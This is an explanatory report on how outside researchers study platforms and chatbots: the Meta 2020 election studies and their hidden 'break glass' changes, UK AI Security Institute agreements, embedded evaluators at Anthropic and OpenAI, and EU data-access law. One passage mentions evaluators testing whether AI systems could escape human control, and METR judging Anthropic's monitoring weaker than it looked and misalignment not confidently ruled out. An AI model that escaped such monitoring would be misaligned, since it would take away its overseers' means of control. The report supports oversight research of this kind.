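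Former Meta employees told Wagner that the company's researchers would answer a precise question truthfully but probably wouldn't volunteer anything more. In one episode that fits this description, the academics on a paper asked for data on who was connected to whom, and Meta refused. After *Science* accepted the paper, one of the academics remarked that it would have been nice to have the data. A Meta researcher replied that it would have been possible, and that another team on the project was already using similar data. Wagner couldn't tell whether this was evasion or a misunderstanding.

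Meta's researchers also suggested publishing the papers on the experiments first, having told Wagner that the experiments were the least likely to find large effects. The first headlines were therefore mostly favorable to Facebook. But the academics had good reasons of their own to agree, because the experiments were the quickest to analyze and the easiest to get into a leading journal.

Wagner concluded that the work was rigorous and trustworthy, but that it was "independence by permission" and not a model for future research. This seems right, because Meta decided what the academics could study, even though they were free to report what they found.

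### The 63 changes to Facebook

The weakness of this arrangement became clearer a year later. One of the first four papers, by Andrew Guess and colleagues, compared Facebook's usual algorithmic feed with one that showed the newest posts first. The experiment ran from September 24 to December 23, 2020. The share of content from untrustworthy sources was 40.9% lower in the algorithmic feed, which made the algorithm look fairly good.

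But Meta was changing the algorithm at the time. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* that the company had introduced 63 temporary "break glass" measures to calm its platforms around the election, which the original paper hadn't mentioned. Readers might therefore have mistaken an emergency version of Facebook for the usual one.

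The full list of measures isn't public. *We Know a Little About Meta's "Break Glass" Measures* (Jackson, 2024) describes 12 of them from a leaked congressional memo that Jackson had helped to write. One reduced the distribution of posts in proportion to how likely Facebook's software rated them to be hate speech or incitement, so a post rated 40% likely lost 40% of its distribution. Another demoted posts containing words linked to claims of voter fraud. Meta dropped that measure on November 30, brought it back after the riot at the US Capitol on January 6, and dropped it again at the end of the month.

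Bak-Coleman and colleagues compare this to fitting factories with air filters only while somebody measures the pollution. The comparison describes the effect well but implies a motive that nobody has shown. Meta had an obvious reason to calm its platforms in November 2020 whether or not anyone was studying them. The Wall Street Journal had also reported on Facebook's emergency plans that October, so the measures weren't entirely secret.

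Bagchi and colleagues used another set of Meta's data to estimate how much difference the measures made. They found that untrustworthy sources' share of news views fell by about 24% around the time of the changes. This allows a rough correction. Call the share of untrustworthy content in the newest-first feed *C*. The algorithmic feed had 0.591*C*, which is 40.9% less. If the measures had cut that share by 24%, the ordinary algorithm would have shown

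0.591*C* / 0.76 ≈ 0.78*C*,

or about 22% less than the newest-first feed. On this estimate, Facebook's ordinary algorithm did reduce untrustworthy content, but only about half as much as the paper reported.

The correction could be too large or too small. The measures weren't all in force for the whole experiment, and the two sets of data define "untrustworthy" differently. A surge in false stories about the election may also have hidden part of the drop. It is even harder to tell how the measures affected the paper's better-known finding that changing the feed barely changed people's political attitudes.

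Alongside the critical letter from Bagchi and colleagues, *Science* published an editorial warning that Meta's emergency measures may have influenced the paper's conclusions. Journals usually just print such criticism below the original paper, according to Slashdot's *Science Editors Raise New Doubts on Meta's Claims It Isn't Polarizing*, which quotes The Wall Street Journal's report.

### How the academics replied

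Guess and colleagues stood by their process and their results. They had written in the original paper that the findings might have differed under another ranking system. This is a fair defence of their honesty, but it doesn't fully answer the complaint, because such a warning is weaker than telling readers that the algorithm changed during the experiment.

In a later paper from the same project, *The Diffusion and Reach of (Mis)Information on Facebook*, González-Bailón, Lazer and colleagues (2024) were much more open about the emergency measures. They followed about a billion posts from July 2020 to the end of January 2021 and counted those that people reshared at least 100 times. Between July and the start of December, the number of these posts that fact-checkers had rated false fell by about 90%, compared with 30% for widely shared posts in general. The researchers thought the emergency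 measures were probably part of the reason. Misinformation fell most sharply when Meta was intervening most heavily.

The academics on that paper asked Meta for more details of the measures, but Meta didn't provide them. They had to piece together the dates from news reports and leaks, even though ten of their co-authors worked for Meta or had done so during the project. They reported the refusal in the paper, so they could evidently publish a complaint about Meta in a paper that carried Meta's name, but they couldn't make the company tell them what it had done to the platform they were studying.

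The argument has since moved to who decided what counted as misinformation. In 2025 other scholars wrote that the project had given Meta control over how the project's variables were coded. González-Bailón and Lazer (2025) strongly rejected this in *Scientific standards suffer from misrepresenting past work*, though they agreed that companies have too much power over access to data. The critics answered in *Reply to González-Bailón et al* that academics who rely on a platform's own categories and software produce findings that others can't replicate.

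The paper on the billion posts partly supports both sides. Outside fact-checkers decided which posts were false, so Meta didn't control the definition. But Facebook's software helped choose which posts they saw, and Meta then applied their ratings to similar posts. González-Bailón and colleagues acknowledged that they didn't know why some posts were checked and others weren't.

Chatbots make this problem worse, because their makers change them so often. Suppose a university runs a six-month trial on loneliness and OpenAI makes ChatGPT less affectionate in the third month. The researchers might conclude that chatbots are fairly harmless, when they have mostly tested the milder version. Registering the trial in advance wouldn't help, since it binds the researchers and not OpenAI. As Bagchi and colleagues complain, social media companies don't register even large changes to their algorithms.

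A developer that wants outsiders to trust a study could promise to keep one version of the chatbot unchanged until the study ends, or at least give the researchers a dated list of every change. Neither would cost much, and the list could stay confidential until publication. The British trial of friendly chatbots did not need either measure, because the researchers ran the model and altered it themselves.

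### Did Facebook win votes for Trump?

A second dispute shows how a study can be independent in its analysis and still mislead people about harm. *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2024), from the same project, tested what happens when people leave the platforms. The researchers offered about a quarter of the 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users in the study $150 to stay off for the six weeks before the election, and offered the rest $25 to stay off for one week.

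Leaving Facebook made people less politically active, mainly online, but had almost no effect on polarization, turnout or trust in the election. To measure the effect on votes, the researchers scored a vote for Trump as 1, a vote for Biden as −1 and anything else as 0. Leaving lowered the average score by 0.026, with a raw *p* of 0.015. If Facebook made no difference to votes, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large only 1.5% of the time.

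That would normally count as significant. But the researchers were testing eight main outcomes on each of two platforms, or 16 in all. If none of the 16 had really changed, and the tests were independent of each other, the chance of at least one false alarm at the usual 5% level would be

1 − 0.95¹⁶ ≈ 56%.

They had therefore committed themselves to a stricter measure called a *q*-value, which limits the share of false alarms among the results that researchers call significant. The simplest way to calculate it is to multiply the raw *p* by the number of tests and divide by the result's rank, counting from the smallest *p*. The vote result had the third smallest, which gives

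0.015 × 16 / 3 = 0.08.

Allcott and colleagues used a refined version that gave 0.076. They had set the threshold at 0.05, so they reported that the effect was not significant.

The answer depends on how many other things the researchers decided to measure. If they had planned only eight tests, including the three with the smallest values, the same calculation with the same voters would have given 0.04, and they would have reported a significant effect on votes.

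The political scientist Kevin Munger thinks this shows two good rules working badly together. In *The Incoherence of Science Reform*, he points out that adding a question to a huge experiment is cheap, so a committee of 32 researchers will add many. If they must then correct for all of them, each result has to meet a stricter threshold. The most ambitious study of its kind therefore couldn't reliably detect an effect large enough to decide a presidential election. The study's margin of error supports this. If the true effect were exactly 0.026, a study of this size would miss its own threshold slightly more than half the time.

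Bak-Coleman and colleagues' stronger complaint is that, even after the correction, the vote result (0.076) would have passed the 10% threshold that Meta's researchers used in their study of Facebook's benefits. By that threshold, Facebook had a statistically significant effect on how people voted.

This is a fair criticism of Meta, but it isn't evidence that Meta chose the stricter threshold here. The lead academics had the final say over the plan, and they registered it in September 2020, before they could have known which results it would affect. They also listed the result among the four findings in the paper's summary and wrote that the effect was "large enough to be meaningful in a close election".

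They also gave a good reason to doubt the result. People who left Facebook had only a very slightly lower opinion of Trump, and a change that small would usually go with a drop in votes of about 0.008, less than a third of the drop they found. So Facebook may have helped Trump a little among people like those in the study, but the evidence is shaky, and it doesn't show that Facebook had no effect on votes.

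The same thing could easily happen with chatbots. A careful team might measure loneliness, sleep, dependence, delusions and a dozen other outcomes, correct for testing so many, and truthfully report that the rise in dependence was "not significant". The chatbot's developer could then quote that phrase in a press release. The researchers could reduce this risk by choosing one or two main outcomes beforehand, and readers could look at the size of the effect and its margin of error instead of whether it was statistically significant.

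### Britain's agreements with developers

Publicly funded researchers run into the same questions when they need a developer's help. The UK AI Security Institute, which took part in the British trials, also tests new models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, sometimes before release. No British law requires the companies to allow this, so the institute depends on their permission. Several of them agreed to it at a summit at Bletchley Park in 2023, and the government has since signed voluntary memoranda of understanding with all three.

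The December 2025 agreement with Google DeepMind is the most relevant to effects on users. It covers joint research on AI systems that follow instructions properly but still harm people's wellbeing, and the company said it would share models and data. This could show the Institute how people ordinarily use AI systems, which its own trials don't. It would also give DeepMind some influence over the research questions, since both sides must agree on them.

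The Institute depends on the companies for early access, though not for its budget, so a developer that disliked a report could be less helpful next time. There is no public sign that this has happened, and a company that did it would be suspected of hiding something. But the government has other reasons to stay on good terms with developers. Its memorandum with OpenAI, signed in July 2025, also covers investment in computing infrastructure and the use of AI in public services. A minister hoping for a data center may not want the Institute to publish a study that reflects badly on ChatGPT.

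People also move between the Institute and the companies. The Institute's chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, used to work at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Such experience is very useful to a body that has to understand how models work, and the Institute would be hard to staff without it. But it means some staff are judging their former colleagues, and others may be judging people they will later work with.

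The Institute has also accepted company money for research by people outside it. Its Alignment Project, launched in July 2025, gives grants for work on making AI systems behave as their developers intend. The first backers included Anthropic and Amazon's cloud computing business, along with foundations and other public bodies. By February 2026 the fund had grown to £27 million, of which OpenAI had pledged £5.6 million, or about a fifth.

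This is better than a grant directly from OpenAI, because a researcher who applies to the Institute has less reason to please any one company. OpenAI said that its money would go to projects chosen through the existing process. But OpenAI could see before it contributed that the fund was for alignment, which AI companies already want people to work on. A fund to study whether ChatGPT makes teenagers lonely would be a harder test of their willingness to contribute. The Health Effects Institute, which carmakers and the American government fund jointly, shows that an industry will sometimes pay for research into whether its products cause harm.

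### Evaluators inside the companies

The most detailed recent terms of access come from developers' agreements with METR, Apollo Research and similar groups, which check whether AI systems could do dangerous things or escape human control. These groups aren't publicly funded and mostly don't study users, but their agreements are a good guide to the terms developers will accept when they give outside researchers access.

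METR's earlier work at Anthropic relied mainly on documents. For METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the reviewers had a version of an Anthropic report from February 2026 that included five passages left out of the public version. They also had a draft of an internal review and Anthropic's answers to more than two dozen questions. This is far more than the public gets, but like the academics who wanted data on Facebook connections, the reviewers could ask only about things they had thought of.

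Anthropic went further in October 2026, when it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that six METR staff now had access much like that of employees. It compared them to the examiners who work inside large banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

OpenAI argued in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) that outside assessments guard against blind spots and make AI risks more transparent. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), it announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each group works within a scope agreed with OpenAI and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed.

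These terms would need to change for research on users. Readers of a report on hacking can still learn whether the model is dangerous if the details of an attack are left out. But a report on dependence is of little use if it omits how many users are dependent because the company considers this confidential. A contract for user research should let the company remove personal details and trade secrets, but never a finding about harm.

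Delays would also do more damage. An evaluator can refuse a request to wait, but may agree in the hope of being invited back. After six months, OpenAI could say that the findings applied only to an old model. A fixed limit of, say, 30 days would give the company time to check for leaks of private data without letting it delay the results until they were out of date.

An evaluator with inside access to a developer can be more critical than one who keeps a distance, because it can see evidence that the developer withholds from the public. In October 2026 METR reviewed Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm. METR tentatively agreed, but called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than it looked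 from outside.

METR can also risk annoying a company, because losing one partner wouldn't ruin it. It says it raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026. But it can't do this kind of work without access to some developer's models. Goodfire is a company that sells tools for understanding AI systems, and Anthropic has invested in it. That might make Goodfire tougher on OpenAI, but it is hard to call it independent of the industry.

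### The researchers OpenAI dismissed

An evaluator inside a company still depends on employees who are willing to talk. On October 9, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". The Associated Press gives both accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

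The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, and replied that talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three said they feared that how OpenAI had communicated about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

Both accounts could be partly true. Employees can break a reasonable rule about confidential information while doing something useful, and a company can enforce such a rule more strictly when the information is embarrassing. An outsider would have to read the messages to judge between the two accounts.

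The dismissals may make other employees more cautious, whoever is right. An OpenAI researcher who isn't sure which conversations with METR are allowed will probably answer only what is asked, much as Meta's researchers reportedly did. OpenAI announced its agreement with METR and the other three groups about five weeks later, so the evaluators arrived when staff had a new reason to be careful. A company could help by putting in writing what employees may tell an evaluator and promising not to punish them for it. After the Facebook project, Wagner suggested that the law should protect company researchers who share more with outsiders.

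Those employees matter a great deal for research on users. A psychologist at OpenAI may know that the company once tested a less affectionate chatbot and dropped it because people used it less. University researchers couldn't discover this from outside, and an evaluator who had never heard of the test wouldn't know to ask for the results.

### Whether closeness is worth it

The Facebook studies show how researchers can benefit from working closely with a company. By the researchers' count, the Facebook part of the deactivation experiment had more than ten times as many participants as any earlier deactivation experiment. A tenfold increase cuts the margin of error by about two-thirds. Meta could also invite 10.6 million users directly and check how much time participants actually spent on the platform. Wagner thought that the academics couldn't have written many of these papers without the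 company. He also found Meta's researchers generous with advice about methods, though more guarded about data.

But academics had already run a useful experiment with more independence from Meta. Before the 2018 midterm elections, Allcott, Gentzkow and two others used advertisements to recruit 2,897 people for a study of leaving Facebook. They found that leaving made people's views on political issues less polarized, by about 0.10 standard deviations. The much larger study with Meta ruled out an effect of even half that size, a discrepancy nobody would have known about without the earlier study. Allcott and colleagues suggest that the 2020 campaign drowned out any effect of Facebook, or that the two studies asked about different issues. The emergency measures could be a third reason, since some of them were in force during the later weeks of the Meta study.

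The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Emerging Technology & Industry Practice* describes a stricter form of independence. The Institute, a British research group, takes no money from companies and does no consulting or contract work for them, but it interviews their staff and always publishes its findings. This approach works well for learning how AI companies make decisions, but would work less well for counting dependent users, because interviewers learn only what staff choose to tell them. The Institute has also carried out research that a British government department commissioned, so its rule protects its independence from companies more than from the government.

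How closely a researcher should work with a developer depends on the research question. To learn what happens when people give up AI, Zhao and colleagues needed only money from OpenAI, which a public agency could have provided. With more help from OpenAI, they would have had better records of use, but the company would have had more chances to influence the result. Researchers can do little to study rare effects such as psychosis without the company's records, so in those cases a somewhat compromised study is better than none.

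Public money could make close collaborations with developers safer. The academics in the Facebook project could refuse Meta's pay because their universities were rich enough to provide research assistants and a public relations firm. Wagner doubted that researchers in many other countries could do the same. Nine of the deactivation paper's academic authors nevertheless had present or past financial ties to Meta, such as grants, consulting fees or shares. Public grants for anyone working with a developer's data would let a wider range of people take part, including some the company hadn't worked with before.

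It wouldn't stop the company from changing the product or withholding what it knew. Researchers could guard against that by running a smaller, separate study alongside the large one, with their own participants and a model they control. If the results differed, the researchers would know to look for something like the 63 measures.

The table gives rough scores for the cases in this section. "Yes" means the developer had little or no control over that part of the work.

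| Case | Money | Question | Data or model | Analysis | Publication | Careers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook and Instagram election studies | No | Partly | No | Partly | Mostly | Partly |
| Trial of giving up AI (Zhao and colleagues) | Partly | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| British trial of friendly chatbots | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Mostly |
| UK AI Security Institute's tests under voluntary agreements | Yes | Mostly | No | Yes | Mostly | Partly |
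| METR staff at Anthropic | Yes | Mostly | No | Yes | Mostly | Partly |
| Embedded assessors at OpenAI | Depends on the group | Partly | No | Yes | Partly | Partly |

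## How outside researchers get data with and without a company's consent

A public grant can pay for a team of psychologists, but it doesn't give them access to OpenAI's records. How much this matters depends on what they want to find out. Suppose a government funds a five-year study of teenagers who use chatbots, starting when they are 13. The researchers would need different sources of evidence for different questions.

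| Question | Evidence needed | Who has it |
|---|---|---|
| Do teenagers who confide in chatbots end up with fewer friends? | Surveys of the same teenagers every year | Nobody, until researchers collect it |
| Does a break from chatbots help? | A randomised trial | Nobody, until researchers run one |
| Would a chatbot tell a lonely teenager to stay at home? | Its answers to prepared messages | Anyone with an account |
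| What do teenagers tell it at two in the morning? | Chat histories | The teenagers and the company |
| How many become severely dependent? | Records of millions of users | The company |
| Did an update make things worse? | A dated list of changes and the results of A/B tests | The company |

Researchers can study the questions about friends, breaks and prepared messages with public money alone. To read chat histories, they also need the teenagers' cooperation. To count rare cases or study an update, they need the company's consent or a law that makes it unnecessary.

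### Recruiting users

Researchers can survey ChatGPT users without asking OpenAI. They can find teenagers through schools, keep surveying them if they switch to another app, and include classmates who don't use chatbots.

The main obstacle is cost. Detecting a difference of 0.10 standard deviations between two equal groups of teenagers takes about 3,100 participants in total. If a tenth of them drop out each year, the team has to recruit about 5,250 to have 3,100 left after five years. Paying each participant $100 for a survey at the start and another every year would cost about $2.5 million, excluding salaries. Based on figures from Matias and Epps, a typical public mental health grant might provide about $3.2 million over the same period.

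Surveys are poor at measuring exactly how much people use a chatbot, and even 3,100 people are too few for studying rare problems.

### Scripted conversations and open models

A tester can write messages from an imaginary 14-year-old, send them to several chatbots and compare the replies. Anyone can repeat the test after an update, so it is the quickest way to find out whether a chatbot has become more flattering. The test can't establish how a real teenager would react to the replies.

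Scripted conversations can also easily miss uncommon failures. Anthropic found signs that Claude might be leading someone into false beliefs in roughly one conversation in 1,300. A team that ran 1,000 scripted conversations would have only a 54% chance of seeing a problem that rare. For a 95% chance, it would need about 3,900, and the scripts would have to resemble what people really write.

Software can send that many messages cheaply, but OpenAI's consumer terms have forbidden people to extract its answers automatically, so testers often use the API, a paid connection for software developers. Strauss and colleagues warn that the API may lack much of the fine-tuning and many of the guardrails in an app like ChatGPT. Testers may therefore get bad answers through the API that no teenager using the app would get.

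Researchers have much more freedom with an *open-weight model*, which anyone can download and run. The British trial of friendly chatbots relied on such a model, so no company could close the researchers' accounts or update the model halfway through. But teenagers mostly use finished products that have a memory and a voice and are designed to bring them back, while a model on a university's computer has only the features that the researchers add.

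### Donated chat histories

In *data donation*, users download their own records from a company and give them to researchers. ChatGPT, for example, lets users export their conversations. European privacy law also entitles people to a copy of their personal data, normally within a month, even if a company removes its export tool.

Researchers at Utrecht University have built software that makes data donation less intrusive. It opens the file on the participant's device, extracts what the study needs, and lets the participant review it and delete parts before sending anything. A study of late-night use might collect only the time and length of each message.

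Donated chat histories are more accurate than people's memories and include the chatbot's replies. By surveying the same teenagers every year, researchers could also check whether someone who began confiding in ChatGPT at 14 was already losing friends at 13, which OpenAI usually can't check.

The weakness of data donation is that people who donate may differ from those who don't. Only about half of the participants in the trial by Zhao and colleagues agreed to share records of what they did afterwards. Teenagers may be more reluctant, especially if a parent has to approve, and those with the most to hide are probably the least willing. The donated file also leaves out conversations the user has deleted. The researchers could compare survey answers to see how much donors and non-donors differ, but they couldn't recover the missing conversations.

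Companies can also object when volunteers use software that records continuously. In 2021 Facebook disabled the accounts of researchers at New York University who had asked volunteers to install a browser extension that collected the political ads they saw. Facebook cited its privacy agreement with the Federal Trade Commission. An official at the commission replied that the agreement didn't stop Facebook from making exceptions for good-faith research.

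### Legal protection for good-faith research

Besides closing a researcher's account, which can end a project, a company can sue, and a lawsuit can ruin a small organisation. In 2023 X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that had criticised the platform, accusing it of collecting data in breach of X's terms. A judge dismissed the case eight months later, in March 2024, though X appealed. Even a researcher who expects to win may not be able to afford legal fees for that long.

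A *safe harbor* is a rule that protects people from punishment if they meet certain conditions. In March 2024, Shayne Longpre of MIT and colleagues proposed a two-part safe harbor for people who test AI systems. Companies would promise not to sue researchers who act in good faith and follow rules for reporting what they find. They would also promise not to close those researchers' accounts, and an independent body would decide who qualifies or hear appeals. The second promise is probably more useful, because companies close accounts far more often than they sue.

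Existing protections mostly cover people who look for security flaws. In 2022, for example, the US Department of Justice told prosecutors not to charge good-faith security researchers under the main anti-hacking law. A psychologist who poses as a lonely child to test whether ChatGPT discourages friendships isn't looking for a security flaw. US senators introduced a bill in 2021 and again in 2023 that would have protected research accounts and donated data on large platforms, but Congress didn't pass it.

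Companies can reasonably worry about who would use a safe harbor for researchers. Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, got its Facebook data from an academic, Aleksandr Kogan. About 270,000 people installed his quiz app, which also collected data about their Facebook friends, as many as 87 million people in all. A safe harbor for anyone with a university email address might have covered Kogan, but he would not have qualified for one that required an ethics committee's approval and each person's own consent, and that barred passing on the data.

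### Social Science One and access by permission

Facebook announced a partnership called Social Science One in April 2018, weeks after the Cambridge Analytica scandal broke. Two professors, Gary King of Harvard and Nathaniel Persily of Stanford, led it. Foundations paid for the research, and Facebook had no right to approve the papers. Facebook was responsible only for supplying data on the links people shared and saw.

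Facebook did not release the main dataset until February 2020. It said that it was working out how to protect users' privacy, and in August 2019 the foundations threatened to withdraw. The dataset covered about 38 million links and showed how many people had viewed or shared each one, by age, sex, country and, for Americans, political leaning. Facebook had added random noise to the counts to hide individuals.

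In September 2021 Facebook admitted that the dataset had left out Americans whose political leanings it couldn't identify, about half of its US users. The omission could badly distort a study of political news. If the people in the dataset saw twice as many political links as those missing from it, a researcher would overestimate the average American user's exposure by a third.

The researchers had worked with the data for 19 months without noticing the error, because they had only noisy totals and no list of users to check them against. Fabio Giglietto of the University of Urbino found it because the numbers didn't match those in a separate report Facebook had published on its most popular posts. It seems to have been an honest mistake, since a company hiding it would hardly have published the figures that exposed it.

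Donated data could have caught the error much sooner. If ten randomly chosen volunteers had given researchers their records, and someone had looked for those people in Facebook's source data, the chance of finding all ten would have been about one in a thousand. An auditor would have had to do the search, because nobody can find an individual in noisy totals. A chatbot study could make this check a condition of using a company's data.

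Companies can also withdraw permission. Bak-Coleman and colleagues recall that most social media companies gave researchers extensive access to data in the mid-2010s. Twitter, now X, ended free access for academics in 2023, and Meta closed its research tool CrowdTangle the next year (Boutopoulou, 2026, *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*). A report for a British taskforce, with Boutopoulou as lead author, found that researchers still face significant barriers to data for studying subjects such as children's wellbeing (Gardener, 2026, *Taskforce publishes final report on improving access to social media data*).

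### A legal right to data in Europe

The European Union has gone furthest in replacing permission with mandated access. Article 40 of its Digital Services Act, a 2022 law on online services, gives outside researchers two rights. They can ask a very large platform or search engine directly for data that is already public. They can also apply for data that isn't public, which takes much longer:

1. The European Commission designates a service that has at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population.
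2. The researchers write an application describing the data they want. The company has to publish a catalogue of its data, but they can ask for things that aren't in it.
3. They send the application to the regulator in their own country or in the country where the company has its European base. Their own regulator gives an opinion, and the company's regulator decides.
4. That regulator has 80 working days to approve or refuse the application, or to explain why it needs longer.
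5. If it approves, it sends the company a formal request that sets out the data and the conditions for using it.
6. The company hands over the data or asks the regulator to change the request.

Most of the large companies have their European base in Ireland, so the Irish media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, makes most of the decisions. Its guide, *Vetted Researcher Data Access*, lists seven conditions. Applicants must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, keep the data secure, ask for no more than they need, study a "systemic risk" in the EU, and publish their results free of charge. They don't have to be based in the EU.

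Systemic risks include harm to minors and serious harm to mental wellbeing, so a study of teenagers' dependence on a chatbot should qualify. It is harder to predict how the condition on commercial interests will be applied. A team that had taken a grant from OpenAI would have to disclose the grant and might have to persuade the regulator that the team was still independent.

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025) gives examples of the wide range of data that researchers may request, including individual users' histories, the results of A/B tests, and logs of changes to moderation systems. A regulator could now order a company to hand over the sort of record that Meta withheld from the academics who studied Facebook in 2020.

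A company can object that it doesn't have the data, or that sharing it would endanger security or trade secrets. The European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency's *FAQs* (2025) explains that commercial concerns don't automatically justify a refusal, though they may lead the regulator to set stricter conditions. The company can ask for mediation, but the result doesn't bind the regulator. The company could also go to court, which might delay a study for much longer than the regulator's own deadlines.

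### What the first requests produced

Catalina Goanta and Anda Iamnitchi, who work at Dutch universities, applied with a colleague on the day the system opened, October 28, 2025. They wanted TikTok data on paid political content around Romania's 2024 presidential election. The Irish regulator rejected their application in February 2026 after finding that they failed five of the seven conditions.

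In *If at first you don't succeed*, Goanta and Iamnitchi (2026) describe the mistakes they made in their application. They couldn't prove that they were researchers because their documents weren't in an official language of the deciding authority. They also wrote the application like a grant proposal, although it was a legal filing that could be challenged in court. They now advise applicants to involve their university's lawyers, security staff and data protection officer from the start. A public funder could help a good deal by paying for these staff.

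Regulators had received 49 applications for data access by May 19, 2026, some of them about AI features, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). Brandstätter (2026), in *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review*, quoted an official who said that nobody had obtained data yet. In September, Katrin Weller of GESIS, a German research institute, told a conference that regulators still hadn't approved any applications and that the companies' data catalogues were superficial, according to Bruns's notes on the talk in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (2026).

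AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit, had probably applied for this kind of access to study Google's AI summaries but not yet received anything. It described making one of the first requests in *Are Google AI Overviews killing media pluralism?*, although Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) wrote in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that it was "already using" such access.

Researchers have had a right to public data for longer, with mixed results. The blog snurb.info reports that X rejected about three-quarters of applications, while TikTok approved about three-quarters. The Commission has fined X, partly for obstructing researchers, and a Berlin appeal court ruled against the company for refusing data to a non-profit studying Hungary's elections. These cases suggest that regulators and courts can enforce the law, but an election may be over before they do.

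### Whether the law covers chatbots

The European Commission designated ChatGPT under the Digital Services Act on August 31, 2026, making it the first AI chatbot subject to the Act's strictest rules. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply, according to the Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*, so researchers couldn't yet use the law to get its data in early December. A team that applied in mid-January would wait until about May for a decision, or longer if OpenAI objected.

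The designation may not cover ordinary conversations, such as a teenager telling ChatGPT about a bad day at school, which matter most to this subject. The Commission classed ChatGPT as a search engine, on the basis of the 159.1 million people in the EU who use it to search the web. Vermeulen and Lemoine think ordinary chat might count as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must assess, but they consider the question open. The first researcher to ask for data on emotional conversations will probably have to argue with OpenAI over whether the designation covers them.

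The right to public data is of little use for studying ChatGPT, because almost nothing in it is public except conversations that users choose to share. Companion apps are likely not to be covered at all. Character.AI, whose users may be at greater risk than the average ChatGPT user, had about 20 million monthly users worldwide in 2025, less than half the number it would need in the EU alone to be covered.

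### The case for keeping chats private

People tell chatbots things they wouldn't post on Facebook or say to a doctor. A 15-year-old may describe an eating disorder, a crush or a violent father, and the father hasn't agreed to be studied. European law can allow researchers to use such data without asking each user, if the research serves a sufficient public interest. If teenagers learned that professors might read their messages, some would stop asking for help, including a few who badly need it.

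Removing names from chat logs isn't enough to protect users' privacy, because people can be identified even from their searches, which contain far less detail. In 2006 the internet company AOL published about 20 million searches by some 650,000 people, with numbers in place of their names. Reporters at The New York Times soon identified one of them, a 62-year-old widow in Georgia, from what she had looked up.

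Researchers can analyze chats in a *secure room*, which may be a locked-down computer system rather than a physical room. They can read conversations there, for example to check whether a classifier is right, but they can't copy them, and staff check every result before it leaves the room. Another team can't check the work without getting into the same room, and few journals are used to reviewing studies of data they can't see. If the company runs the room, it can also watch what the researchers look for, so a public body would be a better host.

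With *aggregated queries*, researchers send in a question and receive only a number. OpenSAFELY, a British system for studying medical records, works roughly this way. Researchers write their programs using made-up data, and the system runs them on real patients' records, which the researchers never see. Researchers studying chatbots could send a company a classifier that flags signs of dependence and get back the number of teenagers flagged each month. They would not learn what the chatbot had said to those teenagers, and they might not notice if the classifier wrongly flagged song lyrics as expressions of despair.

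Even a number can give someone away, if a person asks the same question about a school before and after one pupil leaves. The usual defence is *differential privacy*, the technique behind the noise in Facebook's dataset. It limits how much any one person can affect an answer, using a setting called ε (epsilon). For a simple count, a common method adds random noise with a standard deviation of

√2 / ε.

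At ε = 0.1, a fairly strict setting, the noise is typically about 14 people. If 0.15% of a million teenagers showed signs of heightened attachment, the count would be 1,500 and the noise would change it by only about 1%. Among 10,000 teenagers, the count would be 15, and the noise would be nearly as large. Each additional question also weakens the protection. To ask 100 questions about the million teenagers with the same total protection, researchers would have to make ε a hundred times smaller for each. The noise would then be about 1,400, nearly as large as the count of 1,500. Differential privacy therefore works well for a few questions about very large groups, but poorly for rare harms or small groups.

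An *independent approval board* can decide which studies justify the intrusion on users' privacy. It should include scientists, young people and parents, and the company shouldn't appoint it. A board adds months of delay. It also tends to refuse unusual projects, because its members will be blamed for a leak but get little credit for a discovery. It would help to set a deadline for decisions and have the board publish its reasons for each refusal.

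Reading people's conversations is the most intrusive method, so researchers should do it only with those people's consent and use aggregated queries for everyone else. They could check a classifier on donated chats before running it on millions of accounts. Donors may write differently from other users, so the check would be imperfect, but researchers wouldn't have to read anyone's messages without permission.

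### A five-year study of teenagers

The best design for the teenage study would recruit the 5,250 participants in several EU countries, so that the team could also use Article 40, and survey them every year. Each year the researchers would also ask them to donate their chat histories. Every few months the researchers would run the same scripted conversations on the chatbots the teenagers used most. This would give the team its own dated record of how the products changed, even if no company provided a list of changes.

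Researchers can do this much without any company's consent. They could establish whether teenagers who confide in chatbots go on to lose friends, and what the chatbots said to those who donated their chat histories. Like the existing surveys of chatbot users, this research couldn't establish that the chatbots caused the loss.

To test cause and effect, the team could offer a randomly chosen half of the teenagers a month without chatbots each year. Short breaks can understate harm, so a better test of long-term use would be to discourage companion apps in randomly chosen schools for the whole five years. But if only a fifth of pupils took the advice, an effect of 0.10 standard deviations on each of them would average 0.02 across all pupils in those schools, and detecting that would take about 77,500 pupils. If five years of confiding in the apps had an effect three times as large, about 8,600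 would be enough, plus some extra because pupils in the same school resemble each other.

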